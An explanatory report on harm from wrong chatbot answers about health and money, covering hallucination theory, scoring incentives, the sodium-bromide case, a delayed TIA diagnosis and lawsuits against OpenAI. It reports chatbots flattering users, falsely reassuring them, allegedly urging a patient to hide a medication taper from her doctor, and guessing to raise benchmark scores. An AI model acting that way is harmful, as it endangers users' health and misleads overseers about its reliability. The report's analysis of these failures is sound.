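# Harm from wrong chatbot answers in personal advice on health, money and emotional life

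## What a harmful wrong answer is and how it reaches a person

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to continue a piece of writing plausibly. People use chatbots for office work and homework, but they also ask about symptoms, medicines, savings, visas and marriages, and some then act on wrong answers.

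More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (July 2026). In March, *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in the medical journal eClinicalMedicine, gave the company's figure as 230 million. The editorial also mentions surveys suggesting that over a third of adults in the UK and the US have used a chatbot for mental health support. More than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about budgets, investments and financial plans, according to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026).

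The OpenAI figures are the company's own counts, from announcements of new products. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* is an independent study of a year of ChatGPT conversations that 73,852 people in the US agreed to share. Health and medicine is the main subject of 10.2 percent of these conversations, more than any other subject, and a wider count that includes emotional support comes to 22 percent. (OpenAI's estimate in *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) was just over 5 percent, but of messages worldwide.) Politics, government or law comes up in 7.8 percent of the Rutgers conversations. In about half of those, or roughly one conversation in 25 overall, the person is asking about their own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation. The participants volunteered and may not resemble other users.

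### Three kinds of wrong answer

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact, in fluent and plausible wording. Researchers define the term differently. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, also count statements that lack outside support, some of which turn out to be true. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a November 2026 review of 21 sources, cites these differing definitions as one reason it did not pool the sources' results.

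For someone who acts on an answer, it helps to separate fabrication, harmful omission and false reassurance. A fabrication is a hallucination that invents something that does not exist, such as a rule, a court case or a person. Suppose a traveller asks whether she needs a visa to change planes, and the chatbot tells her about a "short-stay transit waiver" that no government has ever issued. A harmful omission may be true in every sentence and still leave out the fact the person needed to act safely: a man with a cold asks how many paracetamol tablets he can take in a day and gets the right number, with no warning that his cold remedy may contain the same drug. False reassurance makes a dangerous situation seem harmless. A woman writes that her left arm has suddenly gone weak, and the chatbot replies that she probably slept on it. (All three people are fictional.)

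Some hallucinations are false claims about real things, such as a wrong dose for a real medicine. Another example is the advice to give infants water, which the eClinicalMedicine editorial lists among the failures in a test of four major chatbots. But many cases reported as "hallucinations" are harmful omissions or false reassurance. In the same test, the chatbots left out emergency precautions related to miscarriage and suggested that heartburn was likely to be benign without considering the patient's history. Neither answer has to contain a false sentence, which makes the problem harder for a person to check. The traveller can search for her waiver and find nothing, but the man with the cold has no specific claim to look up.

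### Why language models produce fluent falsehoods

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. In post-training, developers adjust it to follow instructions and give answers that people find useful. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues traced models' false statements to both stages. The team, most of them at OpenAI, developed the argument in a follow-up in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

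Pretrained models rarely misspell words because spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur throughout the training text. A stranger's birthday follows no such pattern, so if it never occurs in that text, the model has no basis for preferring any of the 365 dates. But the model has learned that a date usually follows "Her birthday is", so it supplies one.

Kalai and colleagues turned this into a theorem by comparing writing with sorting. Suppose someone mixes true statements from the training text with an equal number of random false ones and uses the model to sort them, counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Then:

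error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false. The ratio |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of erroneous ones, which is small for birthdays because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those in the training text, and pretraining tends to keep it small. So a model that cannot sort true from false in some area will also write falsehoods there, at about twice the rate at which it missorts, even if the training text contains no errors. Under this theory, in a simplified setting, if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text occur exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

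Country capitals recur constantly in training text, and chatbots rarely get them wrong. Personal advice involves both frequently repeated facts and rare ones. The usual dose of a common painkiller is like a capital city, while the fee for one type of visa at one consulate, or the effect of two drugs that doctors rarely combine, is more like a person's birthday.

Post-training should teach a model to answer "I don't know" in such cases, and it does reduce hallucinations. But most of the tests developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing can only help a model's score. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's plain-language summary, compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52 percent of the questions, got 22 percent right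 and 26 percent wrong. The older o4-mini declined 1 percent, got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong. o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy, but if each wrong answer lost a point, it would score −51 per hundred questions, against −4 for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

In the Nature paper, Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple remedy on four leading models of 2025. Each model answered twice and declined if the two answers disagreed. All four gave fewer wrong answers, but their accuracy also fell, which gives developers who want higher accuracy a reason not to use the remedy.

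It is less certain how much scoring is to blame. A model may guess because it cannot retrieve the fact or because scoring gives it no credit for declining, and *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but do not separate them by experiment. Some researchers consider hallucination inevitable whatever the scoring. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, sets out a proof that every computable language model will go wrong on some set of questions and answers. But the proof allows exactly one correct output per question, so "I don't know" normally counts as a failure, and it gives no error rate for the questions people actually ask. OpenAI argues that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can decline when it is unsure, which is the more useful view for a person asking about a medicine.

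This theory explains false statements much better than it explains answers that soothe or flatter. Those come partly from sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users and tell them what they seem to want to hear. Sycophancy comes largely from post-training, in which developers ask people to compare answers, record which ones they prefer, and train the model toward the preferred kind. The model therefore picks up people's preferences, which do not always track the truth. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that people favour answers that agree with them, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says they often favour confident answers over hedged ones. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research* warns scientists that a model tends to agree when they present an interpretation and ask for criticism. Someone who types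 "this lump is nothing serious, is it?" faces the same risk, with more serious consequences if the model wrongly agrees.

### From answer to harm

A wrong answer that nobody believes or acts on usually does no damage. Harm requires a chain of events: a question with something left out, a wrong answer, belief, action, damage and, eventually, discovery. The man with the cold does not mention his cold remedy because he doesn't know it matters. The chatbot gives him the correct maximum for paracetamol. He believes it, takes the full amount on top of the remedy, and exceeds the safe dose. He finds out late, because paracetamol can injure the liver before a person feels seriously ill.

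A pharmacist would probably have asked what else he was taking. OpenAI reports that its newer models have become better at asking for missing context, but the wording of a question can still affect the answer. The eClinicalMedicine editorial describes a test of how ChatGPT Health, a feature OpenAI launched in January 2026, handles triage, which means deciding how urgently a person needs medical care and where. The feature's recommendations became less urgent when family or friends in the scenario played the symptoms down.

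People easily believe wrong answers that read like right ones. Alansari and Luqman observe that early language models often produced nonsense when they went wrong, which a reader could see. Current models stay fluent, and Cossio notes that they often give no sign that they have made something up. This encourages over-reliance, which means acting on a system's answers more readily than their accuracy warrants. Many people also don't get a second opinion. In a March 2026 poll by KFF, a US health policy organisation, about 42 percent of those who had used AI for physical health advice never followed up with a doctor or other professional, according to Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media*. Many of their questions may not have needed a doctor, so the figure measures exposure to wrong answers rather than harm.

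Stakes are what a person stands to lose by acting on a wrong answer. They matter most when the person moves from believing the answer to acting on it, and they depend on the person's situation before the chatbot responds. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up meaning for an acronym, which does little harm, with a hallucination about how much weight an elevator can carry. They propose stating the penalty for a mistake in the test question itself. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75 percent likely to be correct. Ordinary accuracy scoring sets that threshold at zero for every question, regardless of the stakes.

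Error visibility is how easily and how soon the person relying on an answer can tell that it is wrong. If the person sees the error at once, they don't believe the answer and the chain stops there. Once they have acted on it, visibility determines how soon they discover the error, and so how long the damage can continue. The traveller learns at the check-in desk that her waiver doesn't exist, while the man with the cold may need a blood test to find out that the answer he got was wrong.

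Severity is the damage that results, including how long it lasts and how much of it can be undone. It belongs to the damage link, though late discovery can make the damage worse. High stakes do not always lead to severe damage. The woman with the weak arm, for example, may have a husband who ignores the chatbot and calls an ambulance.

A wrong answer can also harm someone other than the person who asked. EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* (2026) reports an OpenAI estimate that US users sent ChatGPT more than 40 million messages a week in October 2026 about healthcare for someone else. A child or an elderly parent may never see the answer and so have no chance to doubt it.

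### What each kind of source can prove

Most evidence about these harms comes from medical case reports, court complaints, press interviews and surveys, which differ a good deal in what they can establish.

In a case report, doctors describe a single patient, usually with examination findings, laboratory results and treatment. A good report establishes what illness the patient had and often what caused it, but it is weaker evidence of the chatbot's role. Unless the doctors saw the conversation, they have only the patient's memory of it, and asking the chatbot the same question later may produce a different answer. A single case also can't show how often such harm occurs.

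A court complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, proves that someone has sued and what they allege. It may quote the chat at length, but the plaintiff's lawyers choose the passages, and the defendant has not yet replied. Dupré (2026), in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, reported on a family that is suing OpenAI over the death of a woman who took epilepsy medication. The title presents the family's allegation as fact. It also differs from the article's one-line description, in which ChatGPT coached her to stop taking the drug. Lowering a dose and stopping a drug are different pieces of advice, and only the full conversation could settle whether ChatGPT gave either. A judgment after a contested hearing is stronger evidence than a complaint because a court or tribunal has considered both sides.

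A press interview gives one person's account, at best supported by chat records that the reporter has read. PBS (2026) carried an Associated Press story about a 42-year-old woman in Texas who asks ChatGPT instead of her doctor about symptoms from her weight-loss injections. The story is decent evidence that she does this, but not of how many others do, for which it cites a poll.

Survey estimates of how many Americans use AI for health information depend heavily on the question, so the three figures here can all be right. Gallup found in late 2025 that 25 percent of US adults had asked AI about their health, a figure that covers the previous 30 days according to the Associated Press. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) puts the share at 32 percent, for chatbots over the past year. Merck Manuals' *More than 3 in 5 Americans Use AI Tools for Medical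 Information* (2026) puts it at 62 percent, from a Harris Poll that also counted Siri and Google Assistant.

Survey answers about good habits are harder to trust. Nine in ten of the people in the Merck Manuals poll who had used AI for medical information said they take steps to check it. A June 2026 KFF poll found that most users of AI and social media are confident they can tell true health information from false, but that few take steps to validate it. Conversation records offer a partial test. In the Rutgers University data, users asked for evidence in 0.22 percent of political conversations and brought in an outside source in 0.36 percent. People may be more careful about medicines than about politics, and chat records don't show when someone checks an answer in another browser tab, but nine in ten is still hard to believe.

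## A man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide

In *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, three Seattle doctors, Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (2025), describe a 60-year-old man who ate sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months and became psychotic. The case is one of the most widely reported examples of harm after a chatbot's advice. Their report, published in Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases, is strong evidence that bromide poisoned him but much weaker evidence of ChatGPT's part in it.

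### Three months on sodium bromide

The man had read that table salt, which is sodium chloride, can harm people's health, and he was surprised to find advice only on cutting down sodium. He had studied nutrition in college and decided to experiment on himself by removing the chloride instead. He later told his doctors that he had consulted ChatGPT and read there that bromide can replace chloride. He bought sodium bromide online and used it as his salt.

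Three months later he went to an emergency department and said he was worried that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no history of psychiatric or other illness, and at first he reported taking no medicines or supplements. The doctors found nothing wrong when they examined him, but his blood tests were abnormal.

| Blood test | Result | Normal range |
|---|---|---|
| Chloride | 126 mmol/L | 98 to 108 |
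| Sodium | 141 mEq/L | within normal range |
| Bicarbonate | 36 mEq/L | above normal range |
| Phosphate | below 1 mg/dL | 2.5 to 4.5 |
| Anion gap | −21 mEq/L | usually a small positive number |
| Bromide (separate test) | 1,700 mg/L | 0.9 to 7.3 |

The anion gap is sodium minus chloride minus bicarbonate, here 141 − 126 − 36 = −21. It is usually positive because blood also contains negatively charged particles that the formula leaves out.

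The man was very thirsty but distrusted the water staff offered him; at home he distilled his own. Within a day he was seeing and hearing things that were not there. He tried to escape, and the hospital put him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. Doctors gave him intravenous fluids, replaced the minerals he lacked, and treated the psychosis with up to 3 mg a day of risperidone, an antipsychotic. As he improved, he explained what he had been eating and described other recent symptoms: acne, small red growths on his skin, tiredness, insomnia, unsteadiness and thirst.

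He stayed in hospital for three weeks, during which his chloride reading and anion gap returned to normal. The doctors tapered off the risperidone before he left, and he was still stable without it two weeks later.

### How bromide builds up

Bromine sits below chlorine in the periodic table, and the body handles bromide much as it handles chloride. Bromide passes readily through the channels that nerve cells use for chloride. It builds up inside the cells and makes them harder to excite, according to *Bromide*, a review of its use against seizures. This effect made it a popular sedative and epilepsy drug in the 19th century. Too much bromide causes bromism, whose symptoms include drowsiness, confusion, rashes, an unsteady walk and hallucinations. Eichenberger and colleagues note that bromism may have contributed to up to 8 percent of psychiatric admissions in the early 20th century. It became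 rare after US regulators ended most uses of bromide in medicines between 1975 and 1989.

The danger comes from repeated doses. *Risks to human and animal health from the presence of bromide* (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2025), a review for the European Food Safety Authority, puts the half-life of bromide in people at about 12 days. Someone who eats the same amount every day therefore accumulates it for well over a month, until the body holds about 17 days' worth. In the review, volunteers took 9 mg of bromide per kilogram of body weight a day for about three months, and the average blood level in different groups ranged from 344 to 638 mg/L. The case report does not give the Seattle man's dose, but simple scaling from the volunteers suggests that 2 to 3 grams of bromide a day, less than the amount of table salt most people eat, could take a 70 kg man to 1,700 mg/L.

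Less bromide may have been enough to poison him because he was also cutting out chloride. The kidneys return both substances to the blood, and the two compete, so a person who eats little chloride retains more bromide. Rats on a salt-free diet cleared bromide at about an eighth of the usual rate. Doctors once used this effect deliberately. *Salt Starvation in the Bromide Treatment of Epilepsy* (1902) recommends a low-salt diet so that patients need only half the usual dose of bromide.

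Doctors treat bromide poisoning with a salt-water drip, because the extra chloride competes with bromide and drives it out through the kidneys. The drip and a diuretic together can bring bromide's half-life below three days, according to Rayamajhi, Sharma and Iftikhar (2023), in *Unexplained Bromide Toxicity Presenting as Hyperchloremia and a Negative Anion Gap*.

### Why the error stayed hidden

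Sodium bromide tastes very like common salt. *Bromide of Sodium*, a medical note from 1871, suggests that epilepsy patients take it like salt, on bread and butter or eggs. The man therefore had no warning from the taste of his food, and the early weeks of his experiment probably seemed to go well. When symptoms came, most of them, such as acne and poor sleep, had more familiar explanations. Then the illness affected his judgement, and although he was right to suspect poison, he blamed his neighbour for it.

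Routine tests also misled his doctors at first. A standard blood panel does not include bromide, and many hospital laboratories, including the one in this case, measure chloride with an electrode that also responds to bromide. His chloride reading of 126 mmol/L would normally suggest dehydration or too much salt, but he had stopped eating table salt. His true chloride level was probably low. Bromide displaces chloride roughly one for one, so the two together stay near 110 mmol/L. He had 21 mmol/L of bromide, which would leave about 89 mmol/L of chloride. Rayamajhi and colleagues saw the same distortion in an 82-year-old man with a similar bromide level. The electrode gave a chloride reading of 135 mmol/L, while a colour-based method that bromide affects less gave 103 mmol/L.

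But the false reading also gave the Seattle doctors a clue, because few conditions cause a strongly negative anion gap when sodium is normal. They consulted poison control specialists, ruled out aspirin-type drugs and high blood fats, and settled on bromism as the most likely cause. His bromide level then tested at more than 230 times the top of the normal range. Bennekou and colleagues cite toxicologists who treat anything above 500 mg/L as toxic and warn of severe poisoning above 2,000 mg/L.

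The man ate an extremely restrictive vegetarian diet and was short of vitamin B12, among other nutrients. A lack of B12 can cause psychosis, so it may have contributed to his. But his bromide level was extremely high, his symptoms fit bromide poisoning, and he recovered as the bromide cleared, so it is hard to doubt that bromide was the main cause.

### A sound answer to a different question

Sodium bromide behaves like sodium chloride in many reactions, so a chemist may well use it as a substitute. Some pool and hot-tub products also contain bromide because it can form hypobromite, which kills germs and is chemically related to the active ingredient in bleach. Replacing chloride with bromide in food is dangerous, since the body needs chloride to maintain blood volume and blood pressure, and bromide cannot safely take its place.

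The man had also replaced the wrong part of the salt, the chloride instead of the sodium. He found advice only about sodium because that is the part doctors worry about, chiefly for its effect on blood pressure. He seems to have taken the lack of advice about chloride as a gap in the research. Real salt substitutes keep the chloride. The one assessed in *Safety of mineral salt containing potassium and magnesium as a novel food* consists mainly of chloride, potassium and magnesium.

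A clinician would have asked what the substitute was for, and would have ruled out bromide once the man said he meant to eat it. A careful clinician would then have asked why he wanted to avoid chloride, and whether he had kidney disease, which can make potassium-based substitutes dangerous. Eichenberger and colleagues think it highly unlikely that a medical expert would have mentioned sodium bromide to someone looking for a table salt substitute.

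In FOX 10 Phoenix's *ChatGPT dietary advice sends man to hospital with dangerous chemical poisoning*, Jacob Glanville, the head of a biotechnology company, argued that ChatGPT ranked sodium bromide highest because chemistry texts often list it as a replacement for sodium chloride. This fits the way language models work, but Glanville had not seen the conversation either.

### What ChatGPT may have told him

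The doctors never had the chat log. They write that the man had read that bromide could replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". It is unclear whether that qualification was part of what he read or was added by the doctors. The Guardian's *Man develops rare condition after ChatGPT query over stopping eating salt* (2025) treats it as something the man read and disregarded. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* attributes it to the doctors, and *ChatGPT Caused Psychosis via Poisoning*, an online forum post, calls the qualification speculation. Gizmodo reported that ChatGPT had apparently told him the swap was safe, a claim that does not appear in the case report.

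The type of error depends on which version is right. If ChatGPT answered a chemistry question and left out that bromide is poisonous to eat, that was a harmful omission. If it recommended bromide as a seasoning, that was a hallucination, but not a fabrication, because sodium bromide exists. Telling him the swap was safe would have been false reassurance. If ChatGPT said the swap was for cleaning, the man missed a weak hint.

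Harmful omission best fits the available evidence. When the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, its answer included bromide. ChatGPT said that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. Al-Sibai's *Man Follows ChatGPT’s Advice and Poisons Himself* reports that the news site 404 Media got a similar result in August 2025, though in that test ChatGPT asked for more context before still giving no warning.

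These tests make the man's account plausible because they show that ChatGPT could produce such an answer, but they do not show that he received it. The question the doctors describe does not mention food, and a chemistry student might have asked it. The man may have told ChatGPT about his diet, which could have made the reply better or worse. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, a retelling from August 2026, reports that the doctors asked how to remove chloride from the diet. An answer to that question would be stronger evidence, but the case report describes only the general question.

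Eichenberger and colleagues had no access to the man's conversation log, and they do not explain why, although ChatGPT normally keeps past conversations in the user's account. They could only infer from the dates that he had used "ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0", and they report testing only 3.5. Repeating a question may not reproduce the original answer, because the answer also depends on what the user typed earlier. The log could have shown what he asked, which model answered, and whether he ignored a warning. Without it, the account of ChatGPT's role depends on the man's memory, and he was recovering from psychosis.

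Even a complete log could not show what he would have done without ChatGPT. According to his doctors, giving up chloride was his own idea. A web search or a chemistry textbook might also have led him to bromide, although a page about sodium bromide would have been more likely to mention that it is toxic. The doctors used the word "influenced" in their title, which is about as strong a claim as the evidence allows.

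In a statement to Fox News Digital, carried by FOX 10 Phoenix, OpenAI pointed to its terms, under which ChatGPT is not intended for treating any health condition and does not replace professional advice. It added that its safety teams were working to reduce risks and that it had trained its systems to encourage people to seek professional guidance. OpenAI did not dispute the case or address what ChatGPT had told the man. That same month, it was promoting its new GPT-5 model as better at health questions, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "the best model ever for health".

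Newer chatbots may well have stopped making this mistake. *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* describes how Illingworth put the man's question to four of them in October 2026. None repeated the bromide error, but Illingworth criticized the answers for what they left out. One person's informal test is weak evidence of how often such an answer might still appear.

### Stakes that the man misjudged

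OpenAI's terms would probably not have stopped him, because he was changing his seasoning, not trying to treat an illness. Someone who asks a chatbot about a heart drug knows that a wrong answer could be dangerous, but swapping one white, salty powder for another looks like a minor choice about food. The danger was far greater than it appeared. Bennekou and colleagues set the tolerable daily intake of bromide at 0.4 mg per kilogram of body weight, or 28 mg for a 70 kg man. One gram of sodium bromide contains almost 28 times that amount. The limit is deliberately cautious, but he was using sodium bromide in place of salt, which people eat by the gram, at almost every meal.

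The man would have found bromism within minutes if he had searched for sodium bromide and poisoning, but he had little reason to search. His college studies may have made him more confident in his reasoning, and he did not have to explain to a pharmacist what he wanted the powder for because he bought it online.

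## Patients who delayed or refused care after a chatbot reassured them

*Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a Swiss case in which a man stayed at home with the warning signs of a stroke after ChatGPT gave him a less serious explanation. His doctors had the chat log, whereas the Seattle doctors never saw what ChatGPT told their patient. Two later lawsuits against OpenAI allege much worse outcomes, but so far only the plaintiffs have given their account.

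### Double vision after a heart procedure

The man was 63 and had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form in the heart. A clot that travels to the brain can cause a stroke. Doctors had treated him with catheter ablation, in which they thread a thin tube into the heart and scar small areas of tissue to block the faulty signals. The procedure carries a small risk of stroke. He was taking rivaroxaban, a drug that makes clots less likely.

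Within four days of the procedure, he had several short spells of double vision. When he contacted the doctor who had performed it, the doctor called the symptoms harmless after-effects and told him to see a general practitioner or go to an emergency department if they came back. When they did, he asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) whether visual disturbance was possible after the procedure. ChatGPT answered that it was, and he stayed at home. About 24 hours later, he had a third spell and called an ambulance.

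At the hospital, a neurologist found tingling, reduced feeling and clumsiness in the patient's left hand. Scans showed no new brain damage, and the symptoms cleared within an hour on the stroke unit. The doctors changed their working diagnosis from stroke to transient ischemic attack (TIA), a brief loss of blood flow to part of the brain that causes stroke-like symptoms but no lasting damage. A TIA is still an emergency because a full stroke can follow within days. They switched his blood thinner, added three other drugs and sent him home symptom-free after two days.

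### How the wording changed the answer

Saenger and colleagues rewrote the man's question and put both versions to ChatGPT and to Google Bard, the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini.

| | The man's question: "Is it possible to have visual disturbance after catheter ablation?" | The doctors' wording: "I have visual disturbances after catheter ablation. Could this be a stroke?" |
|---|---|---|
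| Answer from ChatGPT | Yes. Causes include medication, blood pressure changes and nerve stimulation. Tell your doctor, but it usually passes soon. | It is not an expected effect of the procedure and could be a stroke. Get help at once if it is sudden or severe, and do not delay. |
| Answer from Google Bard | Yes, though it is rare. Causes may include tiny clots travelling to the brain. It is usually temporary, but see a doctor right away. | Yes, it could be a sign of a stroke. See a doctor right away to rule that out. |

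The man asked whether the symptom can happen, and it can. Someone reading about the procedure a month beforehand might have typed the same sentence. Nothing in it shows that he had the symptom that day, that he was seeing double, or that this was the second time. A language model has only the text it is given, and this question called for a list of possible explanations. ChatGPT gave him a list that omitted stroke.

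Unlike the man's question, the doctors' version reports a symptom the person has now and names the stroke. Because the doctors changed both at once, the comparison cannot show which mattered more. They also print only one answer to each question, although ChatGPT can answer the same question differently when asked again. A better test would have added only "I have" to the man's sentence and asked the question many times.

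When Bard was given the man's own sentence, it mentioned clots and said to see a doctor right away, which suggests that the wording was only part of the problem. Saenger and colleagues think Bard's internet access may explain the difference.

Advising patients to name stroke in their question is also of limited use, since many people with odd symptoms don't know what condition to name. This man had already considered a stroke, but he hoped ChatGPT would suggest something less serious and save him a trip to the emergency department. A doctor on the telephone would probably have asked whether he was seeing double at that moment, whereas ChatGPT answered only the question he chose to ask.

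The answer contained no fabrication, but in the report's terms it made a harmful omission by not mentioning stroke and gave false reassurance by saying the problem would probably pass.

### Whether ChatGPT caused the delay

The title of the case report says that ChatGPT caused the delay, which is more than the evidence can support. The man's own doctor had already called his symptoms harmless, and the man was looking for a reason not to go to hospital. ChatGPT also told him that it was important to inform his physician, but that advice was weaker than it looks, because he had already informed one and may well have felt that he had followed it.

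But his doctor had also told him what to do if the symptoms returned, and he seems to have relied on ChatGPT's answer instead. The man later called the doctors' explanation "partly incomprehensible" and ChatGPT's answer a "valuable, precise and understandable risk assessment". Relieved by the answer, he stayed at home. ChatGPT's answer probably contributed to the delay, although he was so keen to avoid the hospital that he might have waited anyway.

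His doctors found no lasting damage from the 24-hour delay, but a stroke during that time could have disabled or killed him.

### A pastor's five weeks in a recliner

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a San Francisco court in July 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT kept him away from doctors for weeks before blood clots in his lungs nearly killed him. The details come from Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), which quotes many of ChatGPT's messages, but his lawyers chose them.

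Winters began using ChatGPT's GPT-4o model in June 2024. He had been ill for two years and felt that doctors had largely dismissed his symptoms. When he asked in October 2024 why his thigh went numb, ChatGPT told him when to seek medical attention and advised him to consult a healthcare provider. His lawyers say that such advice became rarer as he asked more personal questions. By March 2025, ChatGPT was giving him a dosing schedule for supplements.

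On June 4, 2025, he had a dizzy spell at home. Four days later he had a worse one while preaching and had to stop the service. Emergency medics examined him and said he appeared stable. He took leave and spent most of the next five weeks in a recliner because he felt faint when he moved. ChatGPT attributed the dizziness to dysautonomia, a fault in the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure. It told him he was already doing "90% of what a dysautonomia-aware clinic would recommend". On June 10 he was too dizzy to walk back from the bathroom, so he lay on the floor and sent ChatGPT a photo showing how far he was from his chair. ChatGPT explained how to scoot back to it.

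When Winters wrote that people in his church thought he was crazy for not going to the hospital, ChatGPT praised him for choosing a "physiologically sound path to recovery". It often gave its advice in the language of his faith. Hours before his emergency, he asked about tenderness in his groin, and ChatGPT replied that it was very likely minor and "not something dangerous". Such tenderness can come from a clot in a deep vein of the leg or pelvis, where most lung clots start.

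On July 13 he called 911 with chest pain and shortness of breath. He had a massive pulmonary embolism, in which clots block arteries in the lungs. According to the complaint, his doctors concluded that the clots had formed because he had moved so little. They doubted he had dysautonomia and thought smaller clots might have caused his earlier symptoms. The next day, he alleges, ChatGPT encouraged him to recover at home instead of attending the rehabilitation programme his doctors recommended. His wife, a registered nurse, wanted him to go, but ChatGPT called her advice "pressure".

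If the quotations represent the conversation fairly, the main error was false reassurance. If the hospital doctors were right, the diagnosis of dysautonomia was also a hallucination, though not a fabrication, because the condition exists. If ChatGPT never warned him that weeks of sitting still can cause blood clots, that was a harmful omission. The reply about his church looks like sycophancy.

Winters's wording may have shaped the answers too. Someone who asks how to get back to a recliner has already assumed that the recliner is the right place for him, and someone who complains about worried friends partly expects support. ChatGPT's memory feature, which OpenAI had switched on by default, also stored notes about his health and beliefs for use in later conversations, so an early misdiagnosis could have influenced answers weeks later. But the complaint also says that he repeatedly asked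 ChatGPT whether it was certain he did not need professional care. That question was direct, so his wording cannot fully explain the answers.

Some retellings go further than the complaint. Hansen writes in *Florida Pastor Sues ChatGPT for Practicing Medicine Without a License* that one doctor allegedly blamed ChatGPT's advice for making things worse. In the complaint, the doctors blame immobility, and Winters's lawyers blame ChatGPT for the immobility. Hansen also writes that ChatGPT told Winters to seek a doctor's opinion only in one of his first conversations, but the complaint mentions a later suggestion that he discuss his symptoms with a neurologist.

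### Suits over choosing and stopping medicines

David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old Washington man, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medicines, told him how much to take and reassured him when he decided to ignore his doctor. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports that he went into hospital with mental health problems in 2025, soon after he started consulting it. If his account is true, ChatGPT gave him false reassurance, and any wrong doses it suggested were hallucinations.

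The order of events proves little here, because people often start asking about psychiatric medicines because they are getting worse, and Rosenthal was seeking advice about existing mental health struggles. To judge his claim, a court would need to know which medicines he took, who prescribed them, how ill he was beforehand and how ChatGPT responded when he mentioned his doctor.

The woman with epilepsy, whose parents' suit Dupré reported, was a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes an alleged schedule for tapering off her medicine, which would explain why Dupré's article mentioned both lowering the dose and stopping the drug. Her parents also allege that ChatGPT told her to hide the plan from her doctor and to continue even when she had seizures, according to גואטה (2026), in *אל תספרי לרופא* ("Don't tell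 the doctor"), on the Israeli news site ynet. OpenAI responded that newer versions are better at recognising situations that need urgent attention.

### The legal case against OpenAI

Of Winters's eight claims, the one that drew most attention is that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence, which California law forbids. His lawyers use that law to support a claim of negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. Under California's rules of evidence, a court presumes that a defendant was negligent if the defendant broke a law, the breach caused the injury, the law exists to prevent that kind of injury, and the injured person belongs to the group it protects. OpenAI would then have to show that it took reasonable care.

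The first step is difficult because lawmakers wrote licensing rules for human practitioners, and it is unsettled whether a company practises medicine when its software names a diagnosis. OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT supplies information, as a medical textbook does. But Winters alleges that ChatGPT accepted blood pressure readings, gave a diagnosis and drew up a recovery plan, none of which a textbook does.

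His lawyers also cite a newer California law that bars AI systems from implying that a licensed professional is providing the care. This argument looks weak because the law took effect on January 1, 2026, more than five months after his embolism, and the complaint's examples concern ChatGPT's confident tone and its use of his medical history rather than any claim to be a doctor.

Winters also claims that ChatGPT is a defective product. These claims fall under strict liability, so he would not have to prove carelessness. In California a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Winters's lawyers say that ChatGPT's memory, human-sounding empathy, flattery and repeated offers of further help made him dependent on it. They argue that a safer design was possible because OpenAI already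 made ChatGPT refuse some requests, such as those for copyrighted song lyrics. But a request for lyrics is much easier to recognise than a blood clot in a long conversation about dizziness.

A court must first decide whether ChatGPT is a product. Strict liability developed for physical goods, and courts have generally been reluctant to apply it to wrong information in books. The complaint uses the hedged term "mass-market product and/or product-like software" for GPT-4o.

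The design argument helps Winters because a tendency to flatter sick people could be a flaw in the product, whereas a single wrong answer proves little about how OpenAI built it, since no software can be right every time. But he must show that this flaw produced the answers that hurt him. *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026), a Reuters story carried by ARY News, recounts that OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 that made it overly agreeable, then withdrew it and took further steps against sycophancy. Winters's dizzy spells began in June, so he needs evidence that the version he was using by then was still too agreeable. The message about his church may be some of his best evidence.

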